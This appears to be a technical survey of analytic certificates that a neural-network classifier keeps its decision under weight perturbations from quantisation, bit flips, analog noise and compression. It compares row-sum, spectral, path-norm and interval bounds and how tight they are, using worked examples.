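# Guarantees that a classifier keeps its decision under weight noise: analytic bounds for hardware faults, quantisation and compression, and their tightness

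## What does a guarantee against weight noise promise?

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. It computes its answer using a large collection of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until most answers are right. The weights that the hardware later uses often differ from the trained ones. Engineers round weights to fewer bits, or delete some, to save memory and energy. Low supply voltage and radiation corrupt memory cells, and attackers flip chosen bits. Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a small device, which misses the intended value by a random amount. The weight perturbation is the difference between the trained weights and the weights used.

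Many perturbations do no harm, but a few are disastrous. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an attack in which a limited number of bit flips cut accuracy by up to 99%. Testing can uncover such cases but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible perturbations to try. A certificate can rule them out within a specified set of weight changes, called the perturbation set. It is a proof that the decision on a given input stays the same for every change in that set.

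### The margin and the certification problem

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, work with the standard textbook network, a stack of K layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

Φ(k) = ReLU( W(k) Φ(k−1) + b(k) ), starting from the input, Φ(0) = x.

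The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, and the class with the highest logit is the decision. Many networks then convert the logits to probabilities with a softmax function, which preserves their order, so a proof about decisions doesn't need to include it.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, write it as

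γ(x; θ) = h(x; θ)ₜ − max over i ≠ t of h(x; θ)ᵢ,

where θ stands for all the weights, h for the logits and t for the correct class. With logits of 4.1, 2.6 and −1.0, and the first class correct, the margin is 1.5. The decision changes when the margin falls to zero or below, if one counts a tie as a failure.

Certification is then a minimisation problem. Weng and colleagues let every weight move by at most ε, independently of the others, so the perturbation set is a box around the trained weights. They then seek the smallest margin any network in the box produces on the input x. If that minimum is positive, every network in the box keeps the original decision. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can prove this.

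A network with two weights illustrates the minimisation. The input is 1, and a single hidden neuron has weight w₁ = 1. The logit of the correct class is w₂ times that neuron's output, with w₂ = 1, and the logit of the other class is fixed at 0.25. The margin is w₁w₂ − 0.25, which is initially 0.75. If each weight may move by up to ε, the worst case lowers both by ε, and the margin becomes (1 − ε)² − 0.25. It reaches zero at ε = 0.5, which is the true tolerance. The two perturbed weights multiply each other, and in a deep network such products run through every layer. This is the main difference from input noise, which leaves the weights constant.

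### From physical faults to sets and distributions

Before anyone can prove anything, the fault has to become a mathematical object, and the sources of noise differ a good deal here.

Rounding fits the box well. On a uniform grid, the values a stored weight can take are one quantisation step apart, so rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most half a step, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) explain in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. This limit fails for weights beyond the ends of the grid, which move to the nearest end, however far away it is. Nagel and colleagues call the result clipping error. A box of half a step therefore contains the rounded network only if the grid spans all the weights.

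A bit flip changes one weight, possibly by a large amount. Most hardware stores signed integers in two's complement, where the leading bit of an 8-bit number counts for −128 and the remaining bits for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight stored as 85, or 01010101. Flipping the leading bit turns it into −43, a jump of 128 quantisation steps, while flipping the last bit gives 84, a jump of one step. The other six single flips give 87, 81, 93, 69, 117 and 21. The natural perturbation set is therefore a finite list of isolated values for one weight at a time, or for a few weights at once if the attacker can flip more bits. A box wide enough to include the sign flip would have to let every weight in the network move by 128 steps at once, and no useful certificate could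 cover that. Proofs about bit flips therefore need their own methods, which a later section discusses.

The same physical event may need to be modelled with a distribution instead of a set. An attacker who uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, may pick the most damaging bit within reach. Bit flips in a chip running at low voltage are not chosen for the damage they do. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, model these flips with a bit error rate p, meaning that each stored bit flips independently with probability p. They note that in some real chips the errors line up along memory columns instead. Another common fault, in memristive hardware, is a cell permanently stuck at one value.

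For analog devices, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a noise model that earlier researchers fitted to a 64-core chip of phase-change memory. Each weight receives Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the weight. The standard deviation is 1.4% of the largest weight in the same column for a weight of zero, about 5% for a weight half as large as the maximum, and about 12% for the maximum itself. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no box contains it with certainty. Write-verify can still provide a box by reprogramming each cell until its value lies within a tolerance. That box describes the weights at the moment of programming, and later drift would need separate treatment.

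Pruning and low-rank compression change the weights by known amounts. Pruning sets selected weights to zero, so each changes by its own magnitude. Low-rank compression splits a weight matrix into components and discards the weakest. Evans and Tanner show that when this is done in the last layer, the resulting loss of margin can be computed exactly, and the decision flips if the loss exceeds the original margin. For one input and one compressed network, no theorem is needed, because running the network shows whether the decision has changed. The same is true of a rounded network once the rounding is fixed. Proofs become useful when the inputs are not known in advance, or when an engineer wants to know how far compression can go without trying every setting.

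### How large is half a quantisation step?

Some papers state certified radii as a percentage of the weights range, which Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, define as the largest weight in a layer minus the smallest. Engineers think in bits. The conversion is short. A grid of b bits has 2^b values, and if it runs from the smallest weight to the largest it has 2^b − 1 gaps. The step is therefore

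step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1),

the formula that *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) uses. Half a step, as a share of the weights range, is

1 / ( 2 (2^b − 1) ).

The largest rounding error is 1/510 of the weight range (0.196%) at 8 bits and 1/30 (3.33%) at 4 bits. A certified radius of 0.05% of the range therefore covers rounding to 10 or more bits, but not fewer.

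| Bits | Nearest value, grid from smallest to largest weight | Nearest value, grid symmetric about zero | Rounding that may go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.33% | 3.57% | 6.67% |
| 6 | 0.794% | 0.806% | 1.59% |
| 8 | 0.196% | 0.197% | 0.392% |
| 10 | 0.0489% | 0.0489% | 0.0978% |
| 12 | 0.0122% | 0.0122% | 0.0244% |

The symmetric column applies to schemes like the one Zhang and colleagues use, where the step is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. It assumes that the weights reach equally far on both sides of zero. If they do not, part of the grid goes unused and the percentage rises. For weights between −0.2 and 1.0, for example, half an 8-bit step is 0.33% of the weights' range. The last column is for adaptive rounding, which rounds each weight up or down depending on which works better for the network, and so may move a weight by almost a full step. Truncation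 has the same limit, and Stutz and colleagues observe that it is common in practice because converting a floating-point number to an integer drops the fraction.

Many quantisers use a separate grid for each output channel of a layer. A channel's range cannot exceed that of the whole layer, so the layer-wide percentages are still valid, though pessimistic.

Floating-point formats are a more serious exception. NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4, as *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) describes it, gives every block of 16 weights its own scale and rounds the scaled weights to an uneven grid that ends at 6. *Four Over Six* (2025) attributes the format's poor performance mainly to values near 5, which fall in a gap between the grid points 4 and 6. Rounding moves a weight scaled to 5 by one unit, about a sixth of the largest weight in its block, but moves small weights much less. The perturbation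 set is still a box, but its width differs for each weight, and a method can benefit from this only if it accepts such boxes. Zubair and colleagues' method accepts them, but the two older methods they compare it with do not.

All of these figures apply only to the weights. Quantised hardware commonly also rounds the activations, the values passed between layers, and a certificate for the weights does not cover the resulting error.

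### Proof, probability and estimate

Three different kinds of statement are called guarantees. The first is a proof that no weight perturbation in a given set changes the decision, however unlikely that perturbation is. The second is a bound on the probability that the decision changes, which holds if the noise follows the assumed model. The third is an estimate of that probability, made by sampling noisy copies of the network, running them and counting how often the decision changes.

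The two-weight network shows how much these can differ. At ε = 0.6, slightly above the true tolerance, no proof exists because lowering both weights to 0.4 gives a margin of −0.09. Yet if both weights are uniformly random within the box, the decision changes with a probability of only 1.5%. Ten random copies will all keep the decision about 86% of the time. An engineer might accept a 1.5% chance of failure if the concern is manufacturing scatter, but should not if the concern is an attacker.

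If a proof covers all noise in a set, the decision holds with at least the probability that the noise stays in that set. Suppose a method proves that no single bit flip changes a decision, and the network has a million 8-bit weights, or eight million bits. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, two or more flips occur with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, so the decision holds with a probability of at least 99.997%. At an error rate of 1%, which Stutz and colleagues study because it would save roughly 30% of memory energy, the expected number of flips is 80,000, so the single-flip proof is useless. Under Gaussian noise, for all of a million weights to stay inside their intervals with 99% probability, each interval must extend about 5.7 standard deviations either way. On the phase-change chip, that is ±28% of the column's maximum for a weight of half that size. Methods for random noise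 therefore usually bound the probability directly, without first proving that the decision holds for every combination of weights in such intervals.

Such probabilities are only as accurate as the noise model. *Analog Bayesian neural networks* (2025) reports that the noise of real memory devices is not quite Gaussian, and the rare large deviations that matter most for safety are the hardest to check against data.

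Sampling requires a way to draw from the noise but no formula for it, and the resulting guarantee comes with a confidence level. If a thousand independent noisy copies all keep the decision, the failure probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Randomised smoothing methods, which classify by majority vote over noisy copies, also rely on sampling, so *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls their certificates probabilistic, in contrast to the deterministic ones that verifiers give.

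### One input, a region or a whole distribution

Weng and colleagues pose the certification problem for a single input, so the answer does not directly apply to other inputs. Zhang and colleagues require the decision to stay the same under every covered bit flip for every input in a region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. This stronger guarantee protects against simultaneous noise in the weights and the input, but it is harder to prove.

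Users mostly care about the whole distribution of inputs that a system will meet, but researchers usually report a count of certified test inputs instead. Zubair and colleagues, for example, report how many of 200 correctly classified images of handwritten digits they can certify. If the certificates cover the same set of perturbations, no single perturbation in that set can change any of the certified decisions. Extending the result from the test images to the distribution requires statistical inference. If 180 of 200 randomly drawn images have certificates, the certified share of the distribution is about 90%, give or take four percentage points. A theorem about the distribution itself requires assumptions about the data. The analysis of analog mixture-of-experts models mentioned above proves one for a simplified network whose input sequences each contain exactly one token that determines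 the label, which makes them much simpler than natural language.

Under random faults, the probability that a given input's decision changes doesn't show how those changes are spread across chips, which would matter greatly to a manufacturer. Stutz and colleagues treat bit errors as persistent, meaning that a weak cell in a given memory array stays weak. If each input has a 1% chance of a changed decision, every chip might change its decision on 1% of inputs, or one chip in a hundred might change its decision on all of them.

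### Certificates from below, attacks from above

A verification method is sound if it never declares a decision safe when some covered perturbation changes it. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves safety or finds a perturbation that changes the decision. Most of the methods in the following sections are sound and incomplete. They replace the exact set of reachable logits with a larger set that is easier to compute. If no point in the larger set gives a wrong decision, the decision is proven safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the points that give a wrong decision may not be reachable. Zhang and colleagues label this outcome "Unknown", and any failed certificate should be read the same way.

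Complete verification is computationally hard, and harder for weights than for inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares the attacker's question, whether some weights in a box and some permitted input produce an unsafe output, with the certifier's, whether all such combinations are safe. When only the input varies, a ReLU network reduces to linear constraints plus a choice of which neurons are active, which solvers for mixed-integer linear programs can handle exactly. When the weights vary, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and Wurm proves that the attacker's question becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This remains true for a single fixed input and for boxes that shrink as the network grows, so more precise hardware does not remove the difficulty.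 The proof requires a weight that the network uses in two places, as convolutional layers do, and the complexity for a box of unshared weights is an open question. The proof also does not apply to a finite list of bit flips, for which Zhang and colleagues have a complete method.

A guarantee proved sound may still fail on a device, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while devices compute in floating point, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs. Requiring the minimum margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero would probably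 be enough for a network that nobody has tampered with, but not for one designed to exploit these differences.

Researchers usually cannot compute the exact tolerance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so they bound it from above and below. A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes the decision, so the size of that perturbation is an upper bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain radius changes the decision, so that radius is a lower bound. In the two-weight network, an attacker who changes only one weight must lower it to 0.25, a change of 0.75. A certifier who avoids the product by using the simpler inequality (1 − ε)² ≥ 1 − 2ε can prove safety below 0.375. The true tolerance is 0.5, but neither the attacker nor the certifier can determine this from their own result.

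Tightness is how close the certified radius is to that true value. In real networks, the gap between the certified radius and the weight change used by a known attack can be very wide. Weng and colleagues tested a ten-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the last layer, their certified bound was 0.0083, while the attack changed weights by up to 0.073, about nine times as much. In the seventh layer, the figures were 0.000002 and 0.042, a factor of 21,000. The gap arises partly because the certificate's approximations loosen with each additional layer between the perturbed weights and the output, and partly because the attack was designed to redirect chosen images while leaving the others alone, rather than to find the smallest change that would flip one decision.

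## How much weight change can a closed-form bound allow?

The certificates that need the least compute use a formula to calculate a certified radius from the weights, the input and the margin. Evaluating the formula takes little more compute than running the network, so it is practical even for large networks. The difficulty is tightness, which depends mainly on how many layers lie between the noisy weights and the logits.

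### The last layer

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, use the same box of perturbations as Weng and colleagues. Suppose that only the last layer is noisy. It receives a vector of features z, and each logit is a weighted sum of those features. If every weight moves by at most ε, each logit moves by at most ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The correct logit can fall by this amount while a rival logit rises by it, so the decision is safe if

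γ > 2ε‖z‖₁.

With a margin γ of 5 and features z that sum to 50, the certified radius is 0.05. This radius is also the true tolerance. ReLU features are never negative, so lowering every weight of the correct class by ε and raising every weight of the strongest rival by ε reduces the margin by exactly 2ε‖z‖₁. If the biases are noisy too, ‖z‖₁ + 1 replaces ‖z‖₁.

### Noise in earlier layers

When the noise is in an earlier layer N, the error has to pass through the layers after it. Tsai and colleagues follow it step by step. Each neuron in layer N shifts by at most ε times the 1-norm of that layer's input. The ReLU cannot enlarge a difference. A neuron in the next layer adds up the incoming errors, so its own error is at most the largest incoming error times the sum of its absolute weights. Write R(k) for the largest such sum in layer k. At the output, only the difference between the weights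 of the two competing classes matters. The margin between the correct class t and a rival i therefore changes by at most

ε · ‖z(N−1)‖₁ · R(N+1) ⋯ R(L−1) · ‖W(L)ₜ − W(L)ᵢ‖₁,

where z(N−1) is the input to layer N, L is the number of layers, and W(L)ₜ and W(L)ᵢ are the last-layer weights of the two classes. If R is 10 in each of three intermediate layers, the bound grows a thousandfold.

If all layers are noisy, the inputs to each layer are noisy too. Tsai and colleagues add up the new error from every layer, using the formula above to carry each error forward, with the noisy features in place of the clean ones. To get an upper limit on the 1-norm of the noisy features, they run the network once more with ε added to every weight, except in the first layer, where they add or subtract ε depending on the sign of each input. This gives a computable formula for noise in all layers.

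The earlier two-weight network has margin w₁w₂ − 0.25, with both weights equal to 1. The formula bounds the loss of margin by 2ε + ε² and so certifies ε below 0.323, while the true tolerance is 0.5. The certified value is too low because the formula covers changes in either direction, and raising both weights by ε changes their product by more than lowering them does.

The published formula has two faults, however. The main text uses the largest column sum of each weight matrix, while the proof in the appendix correctly uses the largest row sum. More seriously, the formula assumes that adding ε to every weight produces the largest features, which is not always true. Suppose the input is 1, the two first-layer weights are 2 and 0.5 with noise of up to 0.1, and a second-layer neuron has noiseless weights of 1 and −2. Adding 0.1 to both first-layer weights gives the neuron a value of 2.1 − 2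 × 0.6 = 0.9, but raising the first and lowering the second by 0.1 gives 2.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.3.

This error can produce a false certificate. Suppose the network has two copies of that neuron, which both classes weight equally, and a third neuron that alone supports the correct class, with a last-layer weight difference of 1. The third neuron sums two further first-layer values of 1 with weights 1 and 2, so its value and the margin are both 3. If the last-layer weights can move by up to 0.26, the formula bounds the loss of margin at 2.952, even with row sums, and so certifies the decision. However, a perturbation inside the box reduces the margin to −0.056.

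A simple repair is to run the extra pass with the absolute value of each weight plus ε. The resulting bound is sound but loose, giving 3.3 for the neuron that can reach only 1.3. Tsai and colleagues use their bound mainly as a training penalty, where an occasional violation does less harm than in a certificate.

### Spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖ here, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use it to bound the effect of weight changes. Their aim was to explain why networks perform well on data they have not seen, but the lemma also works as a certificate. For a ReLU network with d layers, weight matrices Wᵢ and perturbations Uᵢ, the logits move by a distance of at most

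e · ‖x‖ · (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖) · ( ‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + ⋯ + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖ ),

where e is 2.718… and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. The lemma requires each ‖Uᵢ‖ to be at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d. Two logits that move a combined distance D can close a margin of at most √2 · D, so the decision is safe if the margin exceeds √2 times the bound.

The proof is an induction over layers. Let Δᵢ be the distance between the noisy and the clean output of layer i. Then

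Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ (‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖) Δᵢ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ · (length of the clean output of layer i).

The first term is the error from earlier layers after it passes through the noisy weights. The second is the new error from the noise acting on clean values. The clean output is at most ‖x‖ times the product of the spectral norms of the layers so far. The condition on Uᵢ limits the extra growth caused by noise to a factor of 1 + 1/d per layer, so over d layers it is at most (1 + 1/d)^d, which is below e.

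That last step rounds up generously. Solving the recursion exactly gives

‖x‖ · [ (‖W₁‖ + ‖U₁‖) ⋯ (‖W_d‖ + ‖U_d‖) − ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖ ],

which needs no condition on the size of the noise. For the two-weight network, the lemma certifies ε below 0.138 and the exact solution 0.323, the same as the formula with row sums.

To apply either version to rounding, one has to convert the box into a bound on the spectral norm. If every entry of an h × h matrix moves by ε in the same direction, the perturbation has spectral norm hε, the largest possible in the box. Consider a hypothetical network with four layers of 128 × 128 weights, each layer with spectral norm 2, an input of length 10 and a margin of 5. The lemma certifies changes of up to about 0.00003 in each weight, and the exact solution up to about 0.00009. If the weights span a range of 1, this covers rounding to 14 and 13 bits respectively, whereas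 engineers usually want 8 or 4.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* restates the lemma directly for the margin between two classes.

 The same work, published in 2023, also covers inputs that move by up to a distance δ, by replacing ‖x‖ with ‖x‖ + δ.

### Is exponential growth with depth real?

Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the product of spectral norms need not grow with depth if each norm is close to one. For larger norms the product grows exponentially, and in some networks the output's sensitivity to weight changes does too. For example, a chain of L single weights, each equal to r, multiplies its input by r^L. Raising every weight by a small ε changes this factor by about L · r^(L−1) · ε, so no valid bound on the change can be smaller.

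Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*. They consider all ReLU networks of depth L and width W whose weight matrices and biases have norm at most r, with r at least 1. Over this class, the Lipschitz constant in the weights lies between a constant times L · r^(L−1) and a constant times W · L² · r^(L−1). It is not known whether the extra factor of WL in the upper bound is necessary.

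For r above 1, a single rounding rule can therefore keep the error small for every network in the class only if the number of bits per weight grows at least linearly with depth. With r = 2, each additional layer requires one more bit. This requirement comes from the worst network in the class. A particular trained network may tolerate much coarser rounding, but a formula that uses only the norms gives both networks the same bound.

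### Counting paths instead of layers

Another weakness of norms is that they change if one multiplies the weights entering a ReLU neuron by 10 and divides the weights leaving it by 10, even though the network still computes the same function. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) show in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that such rescaling can make a norm-based bound arbitrarily pessimistic. They instead compare paths, each of which runs from an input or a neuron's bias to an output. A path's value is the product of the weights along it, which rescaling does not change.

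Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path values for weights θ. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, each logit is a sum of path values, each multiplied by an input or by 1 for a bias. The theorem says that if no weight changes sign between θ and θ′, the absolute changes in the logits add up to at most

max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input value. The decision is safe if the margin exceeds this number. To prove it, Gonon and colleagues move from θ to θ′ along a curve that crosses only finitely many changes of activation pattern. They apply the linear formula on each piece and choose the curve so that the pieces add up to no more than the direct distance between the path values.

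The bound requires the condition on signs. If two consecutive weights both change from 1 to −1, their product is still 1, so the path distance is zero. But for an input of 1 the output falls from 1 to 0, because the ReLU between them now receives a negative number. Pruning satisfies the condition, as does rounding to the nearest value on a grid that includes zero, but a flipped sign bit violates it.

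A network has far too many paths to list, but one forward pass is enough to compute the path norm, the sum of all absolute path values. This took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights. If every weight shrinks in magnitude or stays the same, as in pruning or rounding towards zero, the path distance is the difference between the path norms before and after the change. The theorem covers pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, but not the attention mechanism that language models use.

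Rounding to the nearest value makes some weights grow and others shrink, so the difference of path norms no longer gives the path distance exactly. The distance is still easy to bound from above, because it is largest when every weight moves away from zero by half a step, and two forward passes can compute that case.

Gonon and colleagues prove that the path bound is never looser than an older bound based on row sums, provided the largest input value is at least 1. The improvement is at least a factor of roughly L. The path bound can still be looser than a bound based on spectral norms. In the hypothetical four-layer network above, with random weights, the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron sum to about 9. The path bound for two competing logits then guarantees the decision only for rounding errors up to about 0.000007, roughly a thirteenth of what the exact spectral recursion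 allows.

Invariance to rescaling is clearly desirable when comparing two given networks, such as one before and one after pruning. It matters less when the hardware adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight, because this noise affects small weights more, so rescaling changes how much noise the network can withstand.

### The smallest change that produces given logits

The bounds so far limit the tolerance from below. Evans and Tanner also give a formula for the smallest change in a single layer that produces a chosen set of logits. Let z be the vector entering the layer and a = Wz the result of multiplying it by the weights. To produce the new logits, a must become some vector a′ that the later layers turn into them. Many weight changes achieve this, and the smallest is

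ΔW = (a′ − a) zᵀ / ‖z‖², with size ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖z‖.

The size of the change is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Any other solution adds a component that gives zero when multiplied by z and only makes the change larger. For several inputs, a matrix pseudoinverse replaces zᵀ/‖z‖².

The theorem assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that a′ exists. LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, is invertible. ReLU is invertible only where its inputs are positive both before and after the change. If a layer has more neurons than there are classes, many vectors a′ may give the same logits, and the formula gives the overall minimum only for the nearest of them.

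The formula is exact for one chosen set of logits, but an attacker can use any logits that put another class ahead, and some of these may need a smaller perturbation. The size of the perturbation it gives is therefore an upper bound on the tolerance, not a certificate that the decision survives all smaller perturbations.

Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer LeakyReLU network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one input, they chose logits that lower the correct class and raise its strongest rival, each by just over half the margin. They then trained one layer at a time to look for a weight change that would flip the decision, with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the change. The table gives the size of each change, with an asterisk where the decision flipped.

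| Layer changed | Minimum from the formula | Search, λ = 1 | Search, λ = 100 | Search, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566* | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654* | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264* | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195* | 0.110* | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406* | 0.112* | 0.091 |

All seven successful flips were larger than the formula's minimum, the closest two by 6% and 7%, and every unsuccessful change was smaller. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single input, and in the first four layers a smaller flip with different logits would not have contradicted the theorem.

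### The margin-Lipschitz bound

For noise in several layers, Evans and Tanner prove a more general result. Suppose the logits move by at most L times the size of the weight change, both measured in the same p-norm. Any change that flips the decision must then satisfy

γ ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L · ‖Δθ‖ₚ.

To flip the decision, the noise must shrink the gap between two logits by at least γ. The factor in front is the largest possible ratio of the difference between two numbers to their joint p-norm. It equals √2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 2 for the box (p = ∞). If only the last layer is noisy, then L = ‖z‖₁ for the box, and the theorem reproduces the exact condition γ > 2ε‖z‖₁.

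The weight change that a radius allows depends heavily on the norm. A Euclidean radius ρ allows one weight to move by ρ if the others stay fixed. If all n weights may move by up to the same amount, that amount is only ρ/√n, or a thousandth of ρ for a million weights.

The hard part of applying the theorem is finding L. When two or more layers are noisy, no finite L holds for all weights, because the layers' weights multiply each other and the slope grows as the weights do. L must hold throughout the perturbation set, and the row sums, spectral norms and path norms above are ways to guarantee that.

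### Lost cancellation

A small example shows how conservative these guarantees can be. A unit computes h = w, where the weight w is nominally 1 and may change by up to ε. It feeds two identical ReLU units, and the margin is 1 plus the difference between their outputs. The two outputs are always equal, so the margin is 1 for every value of w.

The row-sum bound adds an error of ε for each of the two ReLU units, for a total loss of 2ε. The spectral bound multiplies ε by √2 for copying h into two units and by √2 for subtracting them, which also gives 2ε. The path bound adds a change of ε for each of two paths. All three give a margin of at least 1 − 2ε and so certify the decision only for ε below 0.5, although no perturbation of w can change the decision. Each bound uses the size of an error but ignores its sign, so it adds errors that actually cancel.

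These losses multiply with depth. Suppose each layer has three ReLU neurons, and every neuron adds two of the previous layer's outputs and subtracts the third. If all three neurons start with the same positive value h, every later neuron also has the value h + h − h = h, so an error of ε in h stays ε at every layer. But the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron sum to 3, so the error bound triples at each layer and reaches 59,049ε after ten layers.

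Weights of mixed sign also make the bound loose in trained networks, although their contributions cancel less neatly there. In a linear network with n neurons per layer and weights of equal size and random sign, multiplying row sums overestimates the worst error by a factor of about √n for each additional layer, or ten when n = 100. Multiplying spectral norms overestimates it by less, somewhat under a factor of two per layer.

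In another experiment, Evans and Tanner trained a ten-layer linear network with 32 neurons per hidden layer on 1,000 points from the same four-class problem. They then changed the label of one point and retrained the network, with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. When they retrained one layer at a time, the weight change was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose gradually with depth and fell again in the last. The margin-Lipschitz bound, which keeps the cancellation between layers, followed this pattern closely, and no retrained network violated it. When they allowed the first k layers to change together, the total change shrank as k grew.

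The bound did much better here than its worst-case dependence on depth would suggest, and the reason lies in how they computed L. In a linear network, one can multiply the later weight matrices together first and then take the norm of the result:

L = ‖W(M) ⋯ W(N+1)‖ · ‖z‖,

where M is the number of layers, N the noisy layer and z its input. Opposing weights cancel in the multiplication, before the norm discards their signs. Evans and Tanner state this formula for any activation function that does not enlarge differences, but with ReLUs it can fail. Let one layer turn h into h and −h, and let the next add the two results. The product of the matrices is zero, so the formula gives L = 0. With a ReLU in between, the output is the absolute value of h, which clearly changes when h does. For ReLU networks, the sound alternative is to multiply the separate norms, which brings the lost cancellation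 back.

### A slope at one point is not a bound

For large networks, a product of norms is usually too pessimistic to be useful, so an alternative is to try to measure L. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every weight, and its largest singular value is the steepest slope at the trained weights. Evans and Tanner estimate this value by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a random direction until it settles on the steepest one. About ten rounds were enough for a stable estimate, each requiring about as much computation as a few network runs.

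This gives a local slope, but the theorem requires a constant that holds for the whole weight change. For example, if the margin is 1 − 100 · ReLU(w) and w = −0.01, the neuron is inactive, so the derivatives with respect to w and the factor of 100 are both zero. The estimated L is therefore zero, which would certify a perturbation of any size. Yet raising w by 0.02 activates the neuron and reduces the margin to zero.

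Products of weights cause the same problem even without a ReLU. If the margin is 1 − w₁w₂ and both weights are zero, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, but moving both weights to 1 reduces the margin to zero. Power iteration adds a smaller error because, in exact arithmetic, it approaches the largest singular value from below.

The slope is exact in the special case where only one layer changes and no neuron switches on or off, because the logits then depend linearly on that layer's weights. A proof would have to show that no neuron switches anywhere in the perturbation set, or bound the slope for every activation pattern that the noise can reach. Power iteration does neither, so the thresholds that Evans and Tanner derive this way for pruned and low-rank networks are estimates, even though the theorem behind them is proved.

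## How much tighter are bounds computed layer by layer?

The formulas above summarise each layer by a single number, such as a norm, which discards information about which errors add and which cancel. A more careful method passes a set of possible values through the network one layer at a time, using the actual value of every weight. The tightness of the result depends on how the method describes that set. Using a separate interval for each neuron takes little computation but ignores how neurons vary together. Linear bounds and star sets keep some of that information but take more computation.

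### Interval arithmetic with uncertain weights

Interval arithmetic gives every neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the weights are exact, multiplying by a positive weight keeps the two limits in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. Adding the products' limits and the bias gives the limits for the next neuron, and the ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

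If the weights are uncertain too, each term is the product of an unknown weight between w − ε and w + ε and an unknown value z between l and u. The product is linear in either factor when the other stays fixed, so its extremes lie at the ends of both intervals. Its exact limits are the smallest and the largest of

(w − ε)l, (w − ε)u, (w + ε)l and (w + ε)u.

In the earlier two-weight network, the margin is w₁w₂ − 0.25 and both weights equal 1. Noise of up to ε per weight can reduce the product to (1 − ε)². Interval arithmetic therefore certifies every ε below 0.5, which is the true tolerance, while the row-sum formula certified noise only up to 0.323.

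A simpler rule avoids comparing four products for every weight. Write the noisy weight as w + δ, where δ lies between −ε and ε. The product is then wz + δz. After a ReLU, z is never negative, so δz lies between −εu and εu. If L and U are the limits that the neuron would have with exact weights, its value lies between

L − ε(u₁ + … + uₙ) and U + ε(u₁ + … + uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the upper limits of its inputs. This is slightly loose, because it lets an input sit at its upper limit in one term and at its lower limit in the other. In the two-weight network the lower limit becomes 1 − 2ε − ε², and the certified radius drops back to 0.323.

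When two layers are noisy, Weng and colleagues use the simpler rule, written in terms of each interval's midpoint and half-width. Their printed lower limit adds ε times the sum of the midpoints instead of subtracting it. For a single weight of 1, an input of exactly 1 and ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a lower limit of 1.1, which is above the unperturbed value of 1. The correct limit is 0.9. The upper limit has the right signs, so the error is probably a misprint.

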